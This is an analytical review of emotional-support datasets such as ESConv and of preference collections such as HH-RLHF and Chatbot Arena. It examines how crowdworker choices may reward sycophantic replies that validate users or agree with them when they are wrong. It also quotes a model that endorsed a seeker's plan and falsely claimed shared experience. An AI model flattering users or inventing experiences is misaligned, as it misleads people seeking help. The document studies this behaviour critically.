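The model tagged only about half as many reflections and restatements as the workers did. If both columns cover the same messages, the totals imply that the model and the workers disagreed on at least 12% of them. The true figure is probably higher, since disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The model is not necessarily right about what a supporter intended, but its labels are consistent with the examples, where workers sometimes seem to have chosen Reflection of Feelings for messages that only expressed sympathy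 or encouragement.

According to the same labels, the seeker's next message showed less distress after 48.2% of suggestions but only 30.4% of questions. Supporters tend to make suggestions late in a conversation, when the seeker is often calmer and about to say goodbye, so this difference doesn't show that suggestions help more.

### From 2,472 conversations to 1,053

Liu and colleagues began with 2,472 conversations. They removed those that the seeker hadn't finished or that had fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. A program then checked these against the criteria below, and 1,053 passed, or 43% of the original 2,472.

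| Criterion | Minimum | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Fall in the intensity of the seeker's emotion | 1 point | Seeker's surveys |
| Supporter's empathy and understanding | 3 out of 5 | Seeker's closing survey |
| Relevance of the supporter's messages | 4 out of 5 | Seeker's closing survey |
| Average length of the supporter's messages | 8 words | Text |
| Average length of the seeker's messages | 6 words | Text |

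The first four criteria apply to the supporter, and Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about how many a supporter had to meet. They give three or more in the heading of the criteria table in the main text, two out of three in the note underneath, and three out of four in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because they mention elsewhere that a conversation could pass without any improvement if it met the other three. The seeker's messages also had to be long enough. If the seeker had skipped the closing survey, the last two star ratings both had to be above 4, which means five stars.

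These criteria don't test whether the support was sound, so bad advice could pass if the seeker liked it even moderately. Alubeto, in *[Dataset] Emotional Support Conversation Dataset*, describes a version of the 1,300 conversations in another file format and gives a sample set of survey scores. The seeker's emotion score went from 3 to 2, and they gave the supporter 3 for both empathy and relevance. That is enough to meet three of the four criteria if the supporter's messages averaged eight words.

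To set the thresholds, Liu and colleagues asked three annotators, who had received the same training as the supporters, to judge whether each of 100 random conversations provided effective emotional support. They then compared these judgments with the results of 13 versions of the rule. The version they chose had kappas of 0.545, 0.659 and 0.525 with the three annotators, an average of 0.576. A version that required the full 5 for relevance had a slightly higher average, 0.590, but it would have excluded more conversations.

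Liu and colleagues call 0.576 "significant agreement", though the usual convention would class it as moderate. They chose the thresholds using the same 100 conversations, so agreement on new ones would probably be a little lower. They also don't report how well the three annotators agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell whether the mismatches came from the rule or from the difficulty of the judgment. The annotators had taken the same training as the supporters, so they were not an independent check.

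One of the rejected versions required the seeker's distress to fall by two points instead of one, and its kappa was only 0.519. The annotators apparently judged the support effective in some conversations that left the seeker feeling only slightly better. All 13 versions required some improvement, so comparing them doesn't show whether that requirement was useful.

The filters also missed some obvious problems. *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (2024) screened ESConv by hand and kept only 400 conversations. It excluded chats that were off topic, jokey or ungrammatical, those that mostly exchanged news about COVID-19, and those that were largely about Mechanical Turk. Some of the excluded chats may still contain decent support, since the aim was to find clean examples for training novices. But ratings and message lengths could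 not show that two workers had mostly talked about Mechanical Turk.

Even in the 400, the researchers had to delete remarks about the task, including "we need to chat a bit more in order to wrap things up". That worker seems to have known that the chat had to reach a certain length, so the 16-message minimum may have led workers to pad some chats, as well as removing those that were too short to help.

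### Did the seekers feel better?

The average intensity of the seekers' emotions fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it, a large drop on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues write that this improvement "demonstrates the effectiveness of the emotional support", but there are several reasons to doubt their interpretation.

They selected the conversations partly for showing a fall. *AugESC* (2022), a later paper by several of the same researchers, confirms that they built the screening criteria from the workers' survey answers. Seekers who left early, perhaps because the chat wasn't helping, were already out of the dataset by then. If *m* is the average fall among the 57% of conversations that the researchers removed, the average for everything they collected is

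$$0.43 \times 1.90 + 0.57 \times m$$

The overall fall is about 0.8 points if the seekers in the removed conversations felt no better on average, and about 1.4 if they improved by one point. The real value can't be known without their ratings, and many of those who left early presumably never gave a second one. The overall fall would match the published 1.90 only if the removed conversations had worked as well as the others, which is unlikely because lack of improvement counted against them.

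Liu and colleagues also revised some of the ratings. In 130 conversations, the seeker's score had not improved by even one point, although the conversation met the other three criteria. After rereading them, the researchers concluded that most of these seekers had misunderstood the scale. The survey asked how intense the negative emotion was, and the seekers had given a high number to mean that they felt good. The researchers revised the scores using the star ratings and the answers to an open question in the closing survey. They say that 92% of the 130 "were revised and included in the corpus", which is about 120 conversations, or 11% of the total.

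This explanation is plausible, since someone who gives five stars throughout, thanks the supporter and then rates their distress at 5 has probably misread the question. But the researchers looked for this mistake only in conversations that appeared to have failed. A seeker who felt worse and entered 1 to mean a low mood would have counted as a success, and the researchers had no reason to check. Correcting only the errors that made conversations look like failures makes the results look better, even if every correction is right.

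The revisions probably have a modest effect on the average. If the 120 seekers had originally recorded no change, and their revised scores show a typical fall, the revisions account for about 0.2 of the 1.90 points. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the published averages include the revised scores. Their larger effect is to hide failures. After the revisions, only about ten conversations with a full set of ratings could still have shown no improvement, so the dataset has almost no examples of support that left someone feeling the same or worse.

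Even if every seeker rated their feelings accurately, the supporter might not have caused the fall in ratings. There was no comparison group, such as seekers who wrote about their problem alone for 20 minutes or talked to someone who hadn't taken the tutorial. Strong feelings often ease with time, and workers who know the task is about support may report improvement because they think it's expected. In about a quarter of the conversations, the problem was in the past, so the first rating may reflect how bad it had been and the second how the seeker felt that day. The measure was a single question rather than a validated scale of distress, and the researchers didn't contact the seekers later to see whether the relief lasted.

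The conversations themselves provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the surveys. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* reports that 95.2% of the 1,300 conversations begin with the seeker in a negative state and 67.3% end with the seeker in a positive one. The first clear sign of recovery comes a little after the midpoint on average, and about half of the seekers' later messages remain positive. This is consistent with real relief but also with politeness, because the analysis counts gratitude as recovery and about half of the total fall in distress occurs in the last fifth of the conversation, when people usually thank each other. About a third of the conversations don't end positively, even though all of them passed the filters.

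Outside readers have been less impressed than the seekers. Zhao and colleagues had interns score the supporters' original replies on seven qualities, apparently out of 5. The lowest average was 3.1, for effectiveness, meaning whether the reply would help shift negative feelings in a positive direction. The seekers' own star ratings averaged about 4.3. The interns weren't clinicians and had no problem of their own to solve, so their scores don't show that the seekers were wrong, but they suggest that much of what satisfied the seekers is hard to see in the replies.

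### Peer support and the later release

Liu and colleagues wanted ESConv to contain the kind of support that peers, friends or families give, and did not present it as counselling. They say they left out parts of conversational support that would be "clear oversteps" for a dialogue system. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) keeps to this account and contrasts ESConv with counselling by experts, but *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes the supporters as "simulating therapists".

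Lee and colleagues call the dataset highly aligned with psychological counselling processes, because supporters choose strategies to suit the situation as counsellors do. They also say that it doesn't capture real-world scenarios or the full range of counselling strategies. The second judgment is closer to what the workers did. Their strategies came from a counselling model, but the version they used left out one of its three stages, and their only preparation was a tutorial and a quiz.

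Most researchers now use the later release of 1,300 conversations. According to CoAI Group, a second round of collection added new topics, including sleep problems, alcohol abuse and difficulties with parents. The seven new topics account for only 95 conversations, two of which are about school bullying. Ongoing depression is still the most common problem, with 351 conversations, or 27%. The shortest conversation has 16 messages, which suggests that the researchers kept the minimum length.

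The release includes the seekers' ratings before and after the chat, so anyone can recalculate the average fall for the conversations that passed. However, the fields that Alubeto lists contain only one final score for each seeker and don't show whether the researchers revised it. Conversations that failed the filters would be more informative, since they could show what unhelpful support looks like and how much the selection raised the average fall. CoAI Group's description doesn't mention any, and thu-coai's *esconv*, the group's copy on Hugging Face, has no file of them.

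## How general helpfulness comparisons are made and what they reward

ESConv contains almost no unsuccessful support, so a model trained only to imitate it gets few examples of bad replies. Preference comparisons partly fill this gap because each one includes the reply the worker rejected. Developers have collected these comparisons mainly to make assistants helpful in general, and most of the messages have nothing to do with distress. But the same reward model scores replies to someone who wants a document edited and to someone who has just shouted at her children, so workers' choices on ordinary requests can also affect how the assistant comforts people.

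### Anthropic's HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. "HH" stands for helpful and harmless, and "RLHF" for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training an assistant to earn high scores from a reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the collection was made. A worker opened a chat with a language model and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the helpfulness task produced about 118,000 in total. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the worse reply.

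Workers on the helpfulness task judged replies to messages they had written themselves, unlike the raters of the EmpatheticDialogues models, who judged replies to other people's stories. But the workers' problems did not have to be real. Partway through the project, the researchers sent their regular workers six ideas for helpfulness conversations, none of which involved a personal difficulty. The ideas included rewriting a text, summarising a long document and asking for a very concise answer.

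Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant, in the hope that a variety of intuitions would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But their detailed instructions did tell workers to look for a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, or to draw out information that would make it easier to help later, and said the assistant should help as a friend or an expert on the subject would. The published excerpts address distress in half a sentence, which says that if a worker describes a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding".

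This tells workers that empathy can count as help, but not how to weigh it against advice, or what to do when the person describing the situation seems to be wrong. Other parts of the instructions could also affect replies to someone in distress. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the assistant calls the pets cute and asks for a description. The instructions mark this reply down as friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need the description. That standard is fair for a question about pets, but a worker who applied it to the exhausted mother's conversation might reject "What happened with the kids tonight?", the kind of question ESConv's tutorial taught supporters to begin with.

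The instructions also discourage self-disclosure, one of ESConv's eight strategies. In another reply to the same pet owner, the assistant mentions a family farm and a son who is good with animals. The instructions call this misleading and say that an assistant may show empathy but "should not claim to have its own independent life". A model trained first on ESConv and then with these comparisons would learn to talk about its own experiences and later lose reward for doing so.

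For sensitive questions, workers were supposed to favour replies that showed humility and suggested seeking expert advice. One trained model's reply to "I am feeling depressed. What should I do?" seems to reflect this. It recommended professional help, sleep, exercise and supportive friends, and ended, "I truly care about you and want to see you happy and healthy." The researchers generated 17 replies and printed the one their reward model ranked in the middle, so they didn't pick it for its warmth. The published instructions don't call for declarations of care. Workers may have rewarded such endings anyway, or the model may have learned them in earlier training.

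### A small group with its own idea of helpfulness

Anthropic first invited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them supplied roughly 80% of the data at that stage. The researchers reviewed those workers' conversations, kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, and hired others through Upwork. The regular group eventually had about 30 people, and the researchers talked to them daily on Slack. They tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. Of the 28 regular workers who answered an anonymous survey, 23 were aged 25 to 44, 20 had a degree and 19 were white. The published results don't include experience in counselling or care.

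The researchers chose workers by their writing because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, but they report no test of this guess. They had workers review one another's comparisons and found that agreement was a poor guide to conversation quality. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder. If the same is true of emotional topics, a strict agreement filter would have removed the workers who brought the most demanding personal problems.

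On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the workers chose the same reply about 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.26 if both groups chose the first and second reply equally often. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect this sample was unusually hard. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on workers' choices. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably noise, such as hasty clicks, that averages out over many comparisons. The rest may reflect different ideas of a helpful reply, and the researchers were no more qualified than the workers to say what helps a person in distress.

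The workers also pressed one of a row of buttons to record how strongly they preferred a reply. The instructions told them to press a button near the middle if both replies were equally good or bad, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. This keeps a model from learning to favour one of two bad replies. It also removes cases in which a worker thought reassurance and a question would have served the mother equally well, so a reward model never learns that both were acceptable. The remaining comparisons all carry the same weight, however strong the worker's preference was.

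### Contractors, volunteers and international panels

OpenAI selected its workers differently for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and gave them written guidelines. The contractors wrote example responses to some messages and ranked several model outputs for others. Most of the messages came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors usually had to guess what someone else had wanted.

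Few of those customers were looking for comfort. In the ranking task, 45.6% of the messages asked the model to generate a text, such as a story, and only 8.4% were chat. To test whether the result depended on the particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues asked others, who had produced no training data, to compare the models. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. The original contractors' general taste in replies was therefore not peculiar to them, but such a broad test reveals little about the small share of messages that might have been personal. The paper acknowledges that the model learned the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

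Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers, who send a message on an open website, read two replies that usually come from different models, and vote for the one they prefer. They ask their own questions, so a person who asks about a breakup may well be going through one. The weakness is that nobody selects or trains the voters, and they can vote for whatever pleases them.

Two other collections draw on people from several countries. For PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, participants from many parts of the world talked to a range of chatbots and scored their replies. For Community Alignment, designed to study how people's values differ, annotators in five countries choose among four replies to the same message. Most of its conversations are in languages other than English.

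It is much harder to find out who judges replies for today's assistants. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied training stage by stage and was limited to three small models whose developers publish the intermediate versions and the recipes. Most developers of open models don't, and the paper describes the detailed recipes of the leading commercial models as inaccessible. Outsiders usually can't learn how a company chose its workers, what it tells them about distress, or how many of the comparisons now come from a language model instead of a person. So the main evidence on what people reward is the older public collections, which may not resemble the private ones.

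### What preferred replies to personal problems have in common

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, looked for personal problems in such collections. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Earlier studies had mostly measured it with factual claims, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France. Requests for personal advice seldom have a right answer, so the researchers used the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants to maintain with others. They count a reply as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, by affirming the user or avoiding any challenge.

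Their set of measures is called ELEPHANT. A language model, GPT-4o, reads a message and a reply and gives a yes-or-no answer on each measure. The researchers applied four of them to preference data:

| Measure | What counts | Possible reply to the exhausted mother |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Reassures or shows empathy, without critique | "Anyone would be short-tempered after three weeks of it." |
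| Indirect language | Hedges, or suggests instead of advising | "It might help to take some time for yourself." |
| Indirect action | Offers only ways to cope or think differently | "Try a breathing exercise before bed." |
| Accepting framing | Leaves the user's assumptions unquestioned | "Here is how to stop failing your family." |

The example replies are invented. The researchers found 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS-Chat-1M (a large collection of chatbot conversations), and 99 in UltraFeedback. Preferred replies were significantly more likely than rejected ones to contain emotional validation and indirect language, but the two did not differ significantly in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

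These results suggest that people favoured a gentler tone, but not that they favoured replies that left a mistaken premise unchallenged. A gentle tone is often right for someone in distress, and the reply can still question whether the mother really is failing everybody.

This result mostly reflects human preferences. A language model made the choices in UltraFeedback, but UltraFeedback supplied just 7% of the requests. PRISM supplied two-thirds, so the finding mostly describes PRISM's participants. The null results are less certain. With 1,404 requests, the test could easily miss a real difference of two or three percentage points, which could still matter once a developer trains a model to maximise the reward. The analysis also can't show that people chose a reply because it was validating. They may have liked something that tends to accompany validation, such as length or polish.

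A more basic problem is that ELEPHANT's validation scorer reacts to any acknowledgement of feelings, even if a correct and independent answer follows. *FIGS* (2026) found this when it tested ELEPHANT's scorers on single replies. By that standard, "That sounds exhausting, but the children deserve an apology" would count in the same way as "You did nothing wrong." *FIGS* also found that replies written to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT passed its sycophancy test, but most failed a separate test of whether they validated the person to a suitable degree. The preference that ELEPHANT found may therefore be only a preference for replies that acknowledge how someone feels.

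The later conference version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops the measure of indirect action and redefines the fifth measure, moral endorsement, as how often a model tells both sides of the same conflict that they are not in the wrong. The number of datasets has grown to four. The researchers still conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, but add that whether it is appropriate depends heavily on context. According to a summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), preferred replies had significantly higher rates of social sycophancy, but the differences were small.

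In the conference version, the 11 models tested offered emotional validation in an average of 72% of replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 22% for people who had answered the same requests online. A worker who compares two replies from such models will therefore often be choosing between two validating replies. Preferring the warmer one doesn't mean the worker would also prefer it to the blunter answer a person might have written.

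### Separating agreement from undue agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta argue that agreement isn't a fault when the user is right. They count a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it goes along with a claim that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Supportive language alone doesn't count.

A language model grades each reply in two steps. It first finds the claims in the user's message and labels each one as, for example, valid, invalid, unsupported (nothing backs it up), contested (reasonable people disagree) or unverifiable (a personal experience, such as being yelled at by a boss). It also notes how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then places the reply on a seven-point scale of agreeableness: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral response (3), omission of relevant concerns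 (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6). Fixed rules then determine from the claim's label and the type of reply whether the agreement was inappropriate.

To check the grader's decisions, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies and discussed the difficult cases. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the replies (kappa 0.84), and in all 24 disagreements it had flagged a reply that the majority considered acceptable. Five annotators with experience of behavioural rules for AI systems helped to label another 99 examples, and the grader matched 93% of those labels. These results are good, but the labels came from AI researchers and policy specialists rather than therapists.

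In the checks, people decided whether a single reply agreed inappropriately, whereas the main results depend on which of two replies is more agreeable. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other language models, agreement among the three graders on that comparison was low, with kappas of 0.29 to 0.41, and much of the disagreement was over ties. All three found the same overall direction in every dataset, so the averages are more reliable than the results for small groups of messages.

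The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice in Community Alignment into pairs.

| Result | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
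| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Pairs compared | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Most of the gap between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena comes from ties. Without ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in both datasets, compared with about 52% in Community Alignment, which is close to indifference.

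Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that in Community Alignment the chosen reply was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. We can't judge much about a taste for flattery from this figure without knowing how many sets of four had a single most agreeable reply. Many can't have had one, since 70% of the pairs are ties.

### When the user is wrong

If workers simply liked to hear agreement, the margins should be about as large for false claims as for true ones. The results differ between the collections:

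| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user as a person | Too few | Too few | −7.7 |

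In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is strong when the user is right and mostly disappears when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is strongest for those invalid claims, so voters seem quite willing to reward replies that agree with them when they are wrong. The paper concludes that the preference for validating replies is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena.

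Even in Chatbot Arena, the overall preference for inappropriate agreement is small. In 10.9% of pairs only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately, and in 8.8% only the rejected reply did, a difference of about 2 points. The difference was 2.3 points in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also tended to reject replies that challenged a claim without good reason, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. People therefore prefer agreeable replies partly because they dislike being wrongly contradicted. That dislike is useful in emotional support, where an assistant that disputes someone's account of a bad day can do harm.

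The margin also varied with the user's openness, which the grader rates as low when users are defensive, emotionally charged or looking for validation. For unverifiable claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin was 17.2 points when openness was low and 5.3 when it was high. In HH-RLHF the pattern was reversed, with margins of 5.6 points when openness was low and 8.4 when it was high. Perhaps the upset voters in Chatbot Arena really were upset and wanted someone on their side, while many of the paid workers in HH-RLHF were playing a part. If so, crowdworkers' comparisons may understate how much people in distress want agreement.

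As the likely harm of a wrong answer rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Anthropic's instructions called for more humility on important questions, which could account for the drop, but nobody has tested this.

The agreeableness scale is an awkward measure of emotional support because comforting people often means disagreeing with them. When the mother writes "I'm failing everybody", a kind reply might be "You're not failing anybody. You're worn out." This would probably count as a challenge because it contradicts her belief about herself, while a reply that accepted her harsh verdict would score as agreeable. Some of the negative margins in Community Alignment may come from people who preferred reassurance that contradicted the user. The category of claims about the user as a person includes both overly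 harsh and overly flattering beliefs, and the published margins don't separate them. Clarifying questions also score below neutral replies, so a worker who wants a supporter to explore the problem would seem to prefer less agreement.

HH-RLHF has limited evidence on such messages. About 92% of its graded examples contain a factual claim, but only 13% contain one about the user as a person, compared with 37% in Community Alignment. Both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena had too few unsupported claims of this kind for a reliable margin. What crowdworkers reward when someone is unfairly hard on themselves is therefore mostly unknown.

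### Why the claim about flattery is narrower now

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted claims by validity and showed that, at least in HH-RLHF, much of people's apparent preference for agreement is a preference for agreement with users who are right. An earlier analysis of HH-RLHF by Sharma and colleagues had found that people tended to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs. That finding supported a common explanation for flattering assistants, which is that people like agreement, so training on their choices teaches it. But good judges would also prefer matching replies if users are often right.

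The comparisons may still be at fault, because a reward model isn't given labels showing whether a claim was valid. If most users in its training data were right and agreement usually won, the model may learn simply that agreement earns reward, and apply this to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they examined the comparisons without training a model on them.

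The differences between the collections also suggest that instructions matter. Anthropic told workers that lying isn't helpful and warned them not to reward false statements, and the margin in HH-RLHF was small for invalid moral claims. Chatbot Arena's voters could follow their own taste, and the margin there was large. But the instructions had limits. Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although a link takes only a few seconds to check and is much easier to check than the soundness of advice to an unhappy person.

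The contrast can't be attributed to instructions alone, because the collections also differ in their people, messages, models and numbers of replies. The many ties in Community Alignment may mean that its four replies took similar positions, which would leave little room for any preference to show. Nationality doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the margin was close to zero for unverifiable claims that people made about themselves or about moral and interpersonal matters, and −14.2 for contested claims about themselves. The last figure is based on only 89 original choices, but it doesn't suggest that Americans in general prefer agreement on personal matters.

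Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative annotators and more varied samples may capture people's objections to undue validation. Community Alignment was built on those principles, and three of the paper's nine authors helped create it. Their suggestion may be right, but a fair test would give similar workers the same pairs of replies with different instructions. The researchers varied instructions this way only for an automated judge.

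### Flattery from earlier stages of training

Yang and colleagues narrow the claim further by showing that models can be sycophantic before any preference training. They followed three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) through each stage of training and tested them with ELEPHANT and two other sets of measures. After learning from demonstrations, each model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

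| ELEPHANT score | Before demonstrations | After demonstrations | After preference training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply after the models learned from demonstrations, while acceptance of the user's framing was already common before then. The criticism in *FIGS* applies here too, so some of the increase may be harmless or even welcome. Base models mostly continue text, and one that learns to answer people will also start acknowledging their feelings.

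As in the other studies, the comparisons still favored sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones on a signal of sycophancy that the researchers derived from the models' internal activity. However, the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples in demonstration training as in preference training, and the demonstrations had about as much of this signal on average.

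These results don't rule out an indirect influence from human comparisons. Yang and colleagues note that leading commercial models generated a sizable portion of the demonstrations, and those models had already been through preference training. A smaller model that imitates the demonstrations could therefore learn habits that workers rewarded in a commercial assistant. The study also used each model's preference data unchanged and didn't train anything on HH-RLHF, so it can't show what crowdworkers' choices would have added.

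## What counts as good support in these datasets

What a model learns from crowdworkers depends partly on what the researchers encouraged those workers to see as good support. The questions people answered about the replies are the clearest evidence of what the researchers encouraged.

| | EmpatheticDialogues | ESConv | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Another crowdworker, reading afterwards | The seeker | The worker who wrote the request |
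| When | After a single reply | After every two supporter messages and at the end | Straight after reading two replies |
| Main question | Did the reply show understanding of the speaker's feelings? | Do you feel better, and how intense is the emotion now? | Which reply is more helpful and honest? |
| What nobody asks | Did the speaker feel understood? Did the reply help? | Was the advice sound? Did the relief last? | What happened when someone acted on the reply? |

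The researchers did not use the raters' answers to choose which conversations went into EmpatheticDialogues, but the question they asked the raters shows what they were looking for. A short reply that names the right feeling in a suitable tone fully meets that standard. In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), a later version of the paper that introduced the dataset, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues leave future research to work out how to balance empathy with giving information.

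Liu and colleagues define success for ESConv in two ways. A conversation is effective if the seeker's emotion is less intense at the end or, "more concretely", if the supporter identifies the problem, comforts the seeker and offers solutions or suggestions. The tutorial taught the second definition, while the surveys mostly measured the first, along with whether the seeker felt understood. A conversation can meet one definition but not the other, since a seeker may calm down before anyone has identified the problem, and a useful talk about a hard decision may leave someone just as sad. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* adds that very different conversations can end in the same emotional state, so a good final score doesn't show which replies helped.

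For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. A worker may choose a reply because it is warm, accurate or thorough, and the data don't record the reason. The worker also chooses before acting on the advice.

### A friend who drinks

Liu and colleagues print a conversation that shows how much these standards can differ. The seeker, a Mechanical Turk worker who rated their sadness at 5 out of 5, had a friend who worked from home and drank almost around the clock. The seeker wanted a way to make him stop and wondered about breaking off contact for a while. A model trained on ESConv replied, "I think it's a great idea! I would do it if I were you!" The seeker said they would probably do it, and at the end of the chat said they felt better.

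A good reply by the EmpatheticDialogues standard might be, "Oh no, that sounds exhausting. I'm so sorry you're dealing with this." It recognises the feeling, matches its tone, and could earn full marks for empathy without mentioning the plan. (This reply and the others suggested below are invented.)

The model's actual reply does well by ESConv's ratings because the seeker left relieved, but it does worse by ESConv's definitions, under which supporters who make suggestions should not "overstep and tell them what to do". A supporter who followed the tutorial might say, "You've been a loyal friend to him. Could you tell him you need a few days to yourself?"

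In a helpfulness comparison, a worker would probably prefer a more complete reply, such as "Taking a break is reasonable. Tell him why, decide how long it will last, and look for a support group for people close to a heavy drinker." This answers the question and gives the seeker something to do. Many workers would probably reject an alternative that only asked what had been happening lately, although a counsellor might well begin with that question.

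### What trained helpers add

The seeker has given two reasons for breaking off contact: to make the friend stop drinking and, a moment later, "I just can't take this anymore." A few weeks of silence might give the seeker a rest without changing the drinking. A counsellor could ask which reason matters more, and what happened the last time the seeker kept away.

Exploration leads to the insight stage, which ESConv left out. According to a description of Hill's textbook, this is where people discover the origins and consequences of their unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. The seeker said they were tired of walking to the shop every day and that the friend could buy his own drinks, so they had apparently been buying the alcohol. A helper might eventually say, "You want him to stop, and you've also been fetching the drink. How do you make sense of that?" This could change how the seeker understands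 the problem, but it could also sound like an accusation if it came too early.

A counsellor can challenge someone more gently, without saying that they are wrong. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) reprints an example from a textbook on motivational interviewing, a counselling style for people considering a change in their behaviour. A client who has had a heart attack avoids exercise because pain is frightening. The counsellor says only, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The client then wonders aloud whether it makes sense to avoid activity to prevent another one. The counsellor answers, "Like staying away from people so you won't be lonely," and the client decides to do a little more.

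In a coding scheme for motivational interviewing, open questions, reflections and advice given with permission count in a counsellor's favour, while advice without permission, warnings, confrontation and self-disclosure count against them (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2025, *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*). On self-disclosure and advice alone, between 9% and 25% of supporters' messages in ESConv would count against them, depending on how often supporters asked permission before suggesting something.

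Other counselling traditions are less strict. Hill (2001), in the research collection *Helping skills*, places self-disclosure in the insight stage, with challenge and interpretation. This suggests that helpers may talk about themselves when it gives the other person a new view of the situation. ESConv instead defines the purpose of self-disclosure as expressing empathy. The model told the seeker, "I was in the same situation", which offered no new view and could not have been true.

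Trained helpers also learn to ask about danger and to recognise when someone needs a different kind of help. The seeker wants the friend to stop drinking, but a person who drinks all day can become seriously ill if they stop suddenly, so the friend should see a doctor before trying. A helper would also want to know whether the friend becomes violent, and whether the friend or the seeker has thought about suicide. The questions in the table above would not show whether a supporter had raised these subjects.

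These skills take time to learn, even at a basic level, but ESConv's supporters had only the tutorial and its quiz. WHO/UNICEF's *Foundational helping skills training manual* covers communication, empathy, collaboration and promoting hope as skills relevant to any helping role. Trainers also assess each helper's competence, so that the help is "effective and non-harmful". WHO's *Problem Management Plus (PM+)* (2018) describes a five-session course for adults in communities facing adversity whose distress makes it hard for them to function. *WHO &#124; PM+ training manual is available*, an announcement from IACAPAP, an international association for child and adolescent psychiatry, puts the training for PM+ helpers at 10 days, or about 80 hours. According to WHO's *Problem Management Plus (PM+) psychological intervention for individuals*, the training manual includes requirements for supervision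 and assessments of competence.

### Feelings and points of view

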